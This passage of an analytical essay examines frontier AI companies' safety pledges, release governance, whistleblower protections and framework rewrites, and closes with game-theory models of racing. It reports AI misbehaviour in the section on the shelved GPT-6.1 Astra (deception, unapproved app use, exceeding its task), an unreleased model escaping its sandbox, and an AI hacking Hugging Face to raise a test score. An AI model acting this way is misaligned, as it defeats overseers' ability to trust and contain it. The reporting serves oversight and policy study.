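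The choice of domains matters more than any of these indicators. One domain, existential safety, covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would rise to about a B-. There is a case for including it, since these companies are trying to build such systems. But a low grade there is mostly a judgment that the companies' plans are inadequate, and it does not show that they broke a promise.

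Bias at the institute would explain low grades overall better than it would explain the order of the companies, because the panel applied the same standards to all nine. The order also resembles the one in the earlier studies, with Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these researchers relied heavily on what companies publish, which tends to favor companies that write a lot about safety. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own domain on safety frameworks.

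The index has one piece of evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. The institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to the survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify such claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A modest framework is also easier to implement than an ambitious one, so a company could look better on this measure by having promised less.

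The institute's panel also did not assess the promise to protect model weights, which had the lowest scores in Wang's study. The institute left it out of the index because companies rarely disclose what they spend on this protection.

Several companies' grades fell between the winter 2025 edition and this one. xAI went from a D to an F, and reviewers criticised four of the leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause. But the institute had also added indicators on military work and serious incidents, which may account for some of the change.

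### What the pledges plausibly changed

None of these studies shows what the companies would have done without the pledges. Wang and colleagues searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, before anyone had signed, so a company could get credit for work it had finished before it made the promise. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did about each commitment. This would help to separate new work from old, though a company might have started the new work anyway.

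The best evidence that the pledge had an effect is the timing of the published frameworks. If the number more than doubled in 2025 to reach twelve, there were at most five when the year began. METR counted all twelve by March. So about seven companies published within a few weeks of the February deadline, and the count stayed the same for the rest of the year. That clustering is hard to explain without the summit. Anthropic had started the practice eight months before Seoul, but the pledge probably spread it to companies that would otherwise have published later or not at all.

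Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed, so signing made no visible difference in China. Five companies are too few to prove much, and Chinese regulators may see documents that the public doesn't, because China requires developers to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before release.

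Red-teaming has become routine at the leading companies. In 2026 the institute's reviewers found documented testing and partnerships with outside testers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The wider group of White House signatories had published much less evidence of red-teaming. By the end of 2024, seven of the sixteen had published enough on internal red-teaming to satisfy Wang and colleagues, and eight had published enough on external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the dangers listed in the pledge. Some of the points were easy to earn. Nvidia received its point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public challenge.

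The pledges may have helped make testing normal, but competition already gave companies a reason to look for faults that would hurt their own customers.

The same difficulty applies to the reports that companies publish with new models. All sixteen signatories had described what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this, since a list of abilities is also an advertisement. Safety evaluations are less useful for selling a product, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published any that met the researchers' standard. Nvidia had released safety test results for its model, but the researchers scored it "no" because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

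## Who inside a company can insist on caution

A safety test restrains a company only if someone who reads the result has the power to act on it. Much of a company's safety culture is hidden from outsiders, but they can check who makes the final decision on a release, who can veto it, who tells the board about a bad result, and whether staff may take a warning outside the company.

Saunders (2024), who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony* that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The leaders of the team working out how to control future systems resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Saunders had quit because he lost faith in the company, so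 this is one side of the story. Still, both of his examples are more about power than attitude, since many people at OpenAI may have cared about security without controlling the budget or the schedule.

### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI the final decision belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the steps around that decision:

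1. *Testing.* Staff test the model and send a report on its dangerous abilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees.
2. *Advice.* The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections.
3. *Decision.* The chief executive or designee decides whether to release the model, and may accept whatever risk remains.
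4. *Review.* The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has no veto. Leadership can decide without it, and the framework states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objected to two launches in a row might not be reappointed. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that the framework doesn't name the members, so outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

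There is a reasonable case for letting the chief executive overrule safety advisers, since advisers can be wrong and a single decision-maker can't blame a committee afterwards. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and launch dates. Overruling the advisers lets a launch go ahead now, while any harm comes later and may fall mostly on other people.

The remaining body that could insist on caution is the board. When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to oversee. By September he had left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. OpenAI said in its *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee would approve a framework with defined criteria for launches. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware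 made the committee's oversight part of the terms on which they let OpenAI restructure, so the company can't remove that oversight just by editing its own policy.

The committee can demand reports from leadership, but it may not know when to ask, because the framework doesn't require the advisory group to take a disagreement to the board. If a chief executive released a model against the group's advice, the directors would learn of it only if the chief executive told them, they requested a document that revealed it, or an employee was willing to bypass the chief executive and tell them.

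From October 2024 until a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together whether to deploy a model. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint most of its directors.

The rewrite gave the trust a stronger role when Anthropic goes ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models already pose much the same danger, so one more adds little. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the trust must then approve the decision. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic picks, according to Anthropic's change log for the policy.

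At OpenAI, a release goes ahead unless the board steps in, whereas a release covered by Anthropic's approval rule can go ahead only if the trustees agree. But the rule is narrow and doesn't require their approval if managers conclude that a model is safe enough without any comparison to rivals.

Google DeepMind assigned the decision to committees. Under its framework of February 2025, a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. The framework listed three councils that might be involved, including an AGI Safety Council. A council that has to approve a release has more formal power than one that only advises, but the framework didn't specify who sat on the councils or whether Google's chief executive could overrule them.

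### Risk officers and internal auditors

Older industries often have two further roles that help people who object. An executive risk officer has the same rank as the heads of product and sales but is not responsible for selling anything. An internal audit department checks whether the company followed its own procedures and reports to the board instead of to the managers it audits. SaferAI's scoring of the safety frameworks covers both roles under governance, where most companies did poorly.

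Neither role appears in the part of OpenAI's framework that assigns responsibilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a risk officer, but in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also its chief science officer. Kaplan presumably understands the models better than an outside hire would, but a bank would hesitate to make its head of trading its chief risk officer, because the same person would be both taking risks and checking them.

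In October 2024, Anthropic published something like an internal audit of its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Companies rarely volunteer this kind of detail. But Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. An auditor who reported to the board might have reached the same conclusions, but they would have been more credible.

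### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions.

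Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. So the behavior that led OpenAI to cancel the model was closely related to its selling point. A customer who leaves an AI system alone with a week's work wants it to make decisions, but not to use apps that nobody mentioned or misreport what it did.

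This is good evidence that a company's internal standards can stop a model shortly before launch. Nor was it OpenAI's only cautious decision that year. In August the company paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for concern, which was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. (Anthropic announced a delay to a training run of its own in November.)

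But stopping GPT-6.1 Astra was probably not very expensive. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). A company that had to go a year without a new model would face a much harder decision.

Outsiders could verify little except that the launch didn't happen in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so it isn't clear when, or whether, the company would have announced it. Without the test results, nobody outside the company can compare the amount of deception with the amount the bar allowed. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about test results for "major deployments", but a model that is never released may not count as one.

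It is also hard to tell whether the framework required the decision. It tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deception isn't on the list, though for a model at the High level it can count as evidence that the safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI may have applied that rule or a separate standard, or its leaders may simply have disliked what they saw. The reason matters because a written rule would give staff who want to stop the next model's launch much stronger grounds than a previous chief executive's caution.

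A company can also keep using a model internally after deciding not to release it. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether a model stayed in the company or went to users, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use. Outsiders see even less of internal use than of public releases.

OpenAI proposed a partial remedy on the day it confirmed the decision. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration. With such a document for GPT-6.1 Astra,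 an independent auditor could have checked the reasons for stopping, and could later check whether the next model was better.

### The price of speaking at OpenAI

When a company overrules its own safety staff, outsiders usually find out from an employee, if they find out at all. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to acknowledge that it existed.

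Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He later wrote that the equity he gave up was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI. On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Altman announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions that allowed it, though Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them.

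OpenAI then released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. OpenAI may have released the others too, since most people have no reason to announce it.

The Right to Warn letter followed on 4 June. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, and AIWI reports that he still works there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

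In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories argued that special company structures would not be enough to overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, enforce none that exists, and do not punish critics by withholding benefits they have already earned.
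2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that OpenAI cited its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee in its reply. Both were new, as the hotline had opened in April and the committee had been formed in late May. The hotline covers part of the second principle, but a company-run hotline doesn't give staff a way to reach a regulator or an outside expert. The committee included Altman at the time, which was a problem for anyone whose complaint was about him.

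### Can a warning be dangerous?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that staff who disclose confidential information can cause danger. This is a serious problem for the fourth principle. A frontier company's secrets include information an attacker would want, such as how to get around a safety filter or which steps in making a pathogen a model explains well. An employee who publishes a test report to prove that a model is dangerous might also show others how to misuse it. The employee might also have misjudged the risk, and nobody can take back a disclosure. A company that expects leaks may also become more secretive internally and stop inviting its most worried staff to meetings.

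The letter partly addressed this. Its signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous channel to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation, staff should try that channel first. Employees would remain free to go straight to the public only while no such channel existed. A company that fears leaks could therefore make them less likely by building the channel.

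This is a decent answer to the charge of recklessness, but it leaves the hardest judgment to the employee, who has to decide whether the channel is adequate and whether it has failed. Someone who has lost an argument may feel that the process failed when the board just reached a different conclusion. And even a perfect channel wouldn't help in an emergency if the company and the regulator both took months to respond.

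### When the danger breaks no law

The letter was addressed mainly to companies because its signatories had little legal protection. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried the signatories was legal.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public, and releases the model. It is far from certain that the company has broken any law. An employee who reported the results in confidence to a government agency and was fired for it might therefore have no legal remedy.

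In July 2024 whistleblowers turned to investor protection law. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and has rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they wanted the agency to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers. The complaint was about OpenAI's agreements, so even a complete victory would not have settled whether its models were safe. AIWI reports that neither the SEC nor anyone else has disclosed any action on the complaint. Five senators did write to Altman in July 2024 to ask for changes to the agreements.

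### New policies inside the companies

The companies moved faster than the regulator. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy bans retaliation and recognises the right to report to government agencies. But AIWI found that the protection against retaliation may not be legally binding, and that it is unclear how separate the people who handle complaints are from executives and company lawyers.

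Anthropic's published policy is narrower, as AIWI explained in a separate review, because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other policies, unpublished at the time, covered everything else. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. In early 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option could be useful because an engineer who isn't sure that a rushed test broke the rules may be willing to ask a question but not to file an accusation.

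According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for clearly stating that its confidentiality agreements can't block warnings about safety. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is obeying a ban on retaliation. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to them and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell from this who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation in such a case discourages everyone who still works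 there.

OpenAI's promises also did not change the law. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI or any rival could legally propose similar contracts again. Even an unenforceable contract can silence someone who can't afford a lawsuit.

### What the law now protects

California and the EU now protect some AI whistleblowers by law, while the main federal proposal in the United States is still a bill.

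| Law | What someone can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the same law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers with the power to act |
| EU whistleblower directive, as the AI Act extends it | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and the public in some cases |
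| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | A "substantial and specific" danger, a security weakness, or a breach of law | The government, or people inside the company |

SB 53 protects people who report certain dangers even if no other law forbids them, which addresses the main complaint in the letter. But the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, so an employee who reported them might not qualify unless the company had also violated another of the law's requirements. The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who found the same test results would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers only reports of legal violations.

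The EU also ties whistleblower protection to illegality, but its AI Act makes more conduct illegal. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may itself be a breach that an employee can report. The whistleblower directive also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. This protection is fairly close to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter.

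The American bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would not go that far. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not it was illegal, and would cancel any contract term that took this right away. An employee who won a case could receive double back pay. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative harms, and wouldn't protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups. It therefore matches Achiam's position on public leaks, while giving staff a protected way to warn the government. The limit on speculative harms could be a problem for people like Kokotajlo, whose greatest fears were about systems that didn't exist yet.

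In 2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, but Congress had not passed it by 20 August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That version would protect contractors as well as employees. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the bill's best chance of a vote. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on AI and that the president still opposed regulation.

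That same month, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate AI safety bill. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people who knew about the talks, an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated the bill. A public resignation can evidently get the attention of Congress, but the person who resigns will not see the company's next test results.

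## Why companies weaken their own safety rules

Staff who try to hold a company to its safety rules can still fail if the company rewrites them. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also revised their frameworks. Some of these revisions fixed rules that worked badly, while others made it easier for a company to continue developing AI when its rivals did.

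### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. The promise remained in place until early 2026. In version 2.2 (2025), the company still promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

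Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from the measures it thinks every frontier developer should take. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide measures.

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its plans for itself differ most for the most capable systems. One threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it would not make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development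 work, test how the model behaves and publish the findings. If it did all of that but failed to make the strong argument, it could still carry on, as long as it explained in a public report why it thought the benefits justified the risk.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model this capable, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a close rival is careless, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back the most.

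The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from an earlier version under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 made this exception the general approach.

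### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic announced the change, it explained that its tests had been less decisive than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a pass didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The political climate had also turned against safety regulation. A single company might be unable to provide the protections that future models would need, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable hacking organisations "currently not possible".

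Anthropic justified this in the policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Uncertainty about biological risk is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic had handled that uncertainty by applying the stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out the danger, and it could have continued to do so. It also withdrew the promise partly because it expected to be unable to build the security it needed, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

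The argument about rivals is stronger and may be right. A pause by one company does little good if several others keep training equally dangerous models. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, but it hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time the most dangerous models arrived, and by 2026 it had lost much of that hope.

Anthropic considered keeping the old wording and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Changing a promise openly is better than quietly making it meaningless. Still, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable itself.

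In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate. Any company has that freedom even without a policy, so the clarification added no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew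 criticism.

OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a change publicly is useful, since a quiet change would break it. The test of whether the change adds to overall risk is much easier to pass. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 80%. People who want dangerous help will probably go to the rival. OpenAI could then weaken its filter to block 85% and argue that this added almost nothing to the danger and that its filter was still more protective than the rival's. A third company with a similar clause could use the same argument the following month.

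Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how little risk the model adds to the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0. The company wrote that it was balancing "safety with innovation", which states an aim more than it explains the change.

A model crosses Meta's threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. Meta probably reasoned, sensibly enough, that holding back a model achieves little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. But if two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model is unique. Under Meta's wording, each company could point to the other's model and conclude that its own was below the threshold.

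The Frontier Model Forum has defended some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker protections. That concern is fair, but clauses that allow this flexibility make each company's standard part of the baseline for the others, so one careless release can lower several standards at once.

### Telling learning from weakening

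Companies also change rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and recorded which changes lowered the frameworks' scores. Anthropic's change log allows a similar comparison.

| Revision | Earlier rule | Later rule | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts test the safeguards | Outside experts "may" receive unredacted documents | No clear one |
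| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement | No clear one |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | No clear one |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Names three councils that might review a model | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" | No clear one |
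| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Choose the tests in advance | Make a case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new dangers or be too cautious |
| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.1 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Reconsider every threshold when safeguards move up a level | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |

These changes are to public documents, and the companies' practices may not have changed. xAI might still hire outside testers, for instance. Some of the new rules may be improvements. Requiring a company to make a case for safety could reveal a danger that a fixed test would miss, although it also gives the company more room to argue.

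One way to tell learning from weakening is to ask whether the reason for a change would still hold if the company had no rivals. An outdated test is a poor test even without rivals, so replacing it is probably learning. The competitor clauses fail this check because they make no sense without competitors. A change that fails it may still be right, but the company is responding to pressure and may well do so again when the pressure grows.

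Stelling and colleagues argue that change logs with reasons would help outsiders judge. To be useful for this, a log would have to show:

1. *The old and new wording side by side.* Anthropic links marked-up copies of several versions, but not of 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite.
2. *The evidence behind the change.* This could be a test result, an incident or a method that failed.
3. *The effect on actual models.* The company should state which current or planned models the old rule would have held back, and whether the new rule would do the same.
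4. *The timing.* Readers need to know who approved the change and which launches were due soon afterwards.
5. *The replacement.* If the company has dropped a protection, it should explain what now guards against the same danger.

Anthropic's revision of 14 May 2025 shows why the timing of a change and its effect on models matter. The company narrowed the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop, in the same month that it began applying ASL-3 safeguards to its models. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

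According to the log, the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat the filters than through theft, since only a few employees would be able to steal a model. That may be correct, but the log doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the old standard in time, so readers can't tell whether the company changed it because it had learned something about insiders or because a deadline was close.

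### A game between two companies

A prisoner's dilemma with numbers shows why a company might weaken its rules even if its managers care about safety. Two companies each choose to be careful and finish their safety tests before a launch, or to be fast and launch without finishing them. Each company earns points that stand for whatever it values, such as profit, market share and good staff. The table gives one company's points, and its rival faces the same choice.

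| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 2 |
| Company is fast | 8 | 4 |

If the rival is careful, the company earns 8 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If the rival is fast, it earns 4 by being fast and 2 by being careful. A company earns 2 more by being fast in either case, so both choose it and earn 4 each, though they would earn 6 each if both were careful.

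Suppose both companies have published a promise to be careful, and one of them breaks it. The other now earns 2, but can earn 4 by rewriting its own policy. Its managers can truthfully say that their caution was no longer protecting anyone. Anthropic made a similar argument for version 3.0 of its policy, but it acted before a rival had forced the choice.

A penalty for being fast can reverse the result. Because speed is worth 2 extra points, the penalty has to cost a fast company more than 2 on average. The average cost is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine:

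chance of detection × fine > 2

With a 10% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 20. A fine of 21 costs a fast company 2.1 on average. Against a careful rival, the company then earns 5.9, slightly less than the 6 it could earn by being careful. Against a fast rival, it earns 1.9, when being careful would earn it 2. With a 50% chance of detection, any fine above 4 is enough. If each point were worth $100 million, better inspection would reduce the necessary fine from more than $2 billion to more than $400 million. This matters because legislators may be reluctant to allow enormous fines, and a small company can't pay one.

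Bad publicity could take the place of a fine, but for most pledges a breach is unlikely to be discovered, and it is uncertain how much discovery would hurt the company.

The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only one faces it, that company is careful and earns 2, while its rival is fast and earns 8. With no rule, both would be fast and earn 4, so the rule leaves the careful company worse off. A company can therefore oppose a rule that covers only itself and sincerely support one that covers everybody.

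The companies might also restrain each other without a penalty, because they launch models repeatedly. Suppose each promises to be careful until it catches the other being fast, and then to be fast in every later round. A company that cheats gains 2 points once, then loses 2 points in each later round because both get 4 instead of 6. If later rounds count as much as the present one, cheating benefits only a company that expects fewer than one more round on average. This arrangement is fragile in AI because a rival may not notice a shortened test for months, and a company that thinks the next model will decide the whole race has little reason to worry about later rounds.

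### When a pledge is enough

Now reduce the reward for being the only fast company from 8 to 5, and leave the other numbers alone.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 2 |
| Company is fast | 5 | 4 |

If its rival is careful, the company now earns 6 by being careful and only 5 by being fast. Once both are careful, neither gains by switching, so this outcome is stable without any fine. But if its rival is fast, a company still does better by being fast, so it is also stable for both to be fast. Each company needs a good reason to believe that the other will be careful, and a credible pledge can provide one.

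The pledge has to be quite credible. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will be careful, it expects 4 points from being careful and 4.5 from going fast, so it goes fast. At an 80% chance, it expects 5.2 points from being careful and 4.8 from going fast, so it is careful. The expected points are equal at a two-thirds chance. In the original game, no amount of trust would have been enough, because going fast earned more points even if the rival was certain to be careful.

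Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have contained the risk fits the version in which a lone fast company earns 5. Anthropic is in effect offering to be careful if everyone else is. This condition is hard to meet because Anthropic requires strong evidence about *all* competitors with such a model, and one secretive company could prevent that.

The lower reward is realistic when carelessness hurts the company itself. For example, an AI system that escapes its developers' control can disrupt their work. In 2026, an AI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported. Deception in GPT-6.1 Astra was also a problem for OpenAI's product, not only for the public.

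Recruits can also reduce the reward for weakening safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this part of a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterward. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but a careful company could plausibly gain staff at the expense of a faster one. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own.

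A reward of 8 fits better when strangers suffer the harm, when outsiders can't see who skipped a test, or when a short lead is worth a lot. The last condition is becoming more important because if a company can use its newest model to help build the next one, an early launch may give it a lead that keeps growing. Companies act on what they think speed is worth, so the belief that the winner will take everything can produce the same race whether or not it is true.

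### How close races become dangerous

The two-company game has only two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can choose any level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety makes a team slower. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its level of safety, wins. The winner's level of safety is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner at 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing one.

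In the model, enmity is how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a team with an enmity of 0.5 gets half a point, and a team with full enmity gets nothing, just as in a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses too much safety, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own. The most safety the leader can afford is its lead divided by the enmity:

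- With full enmity, 0.3 divided by 1 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.
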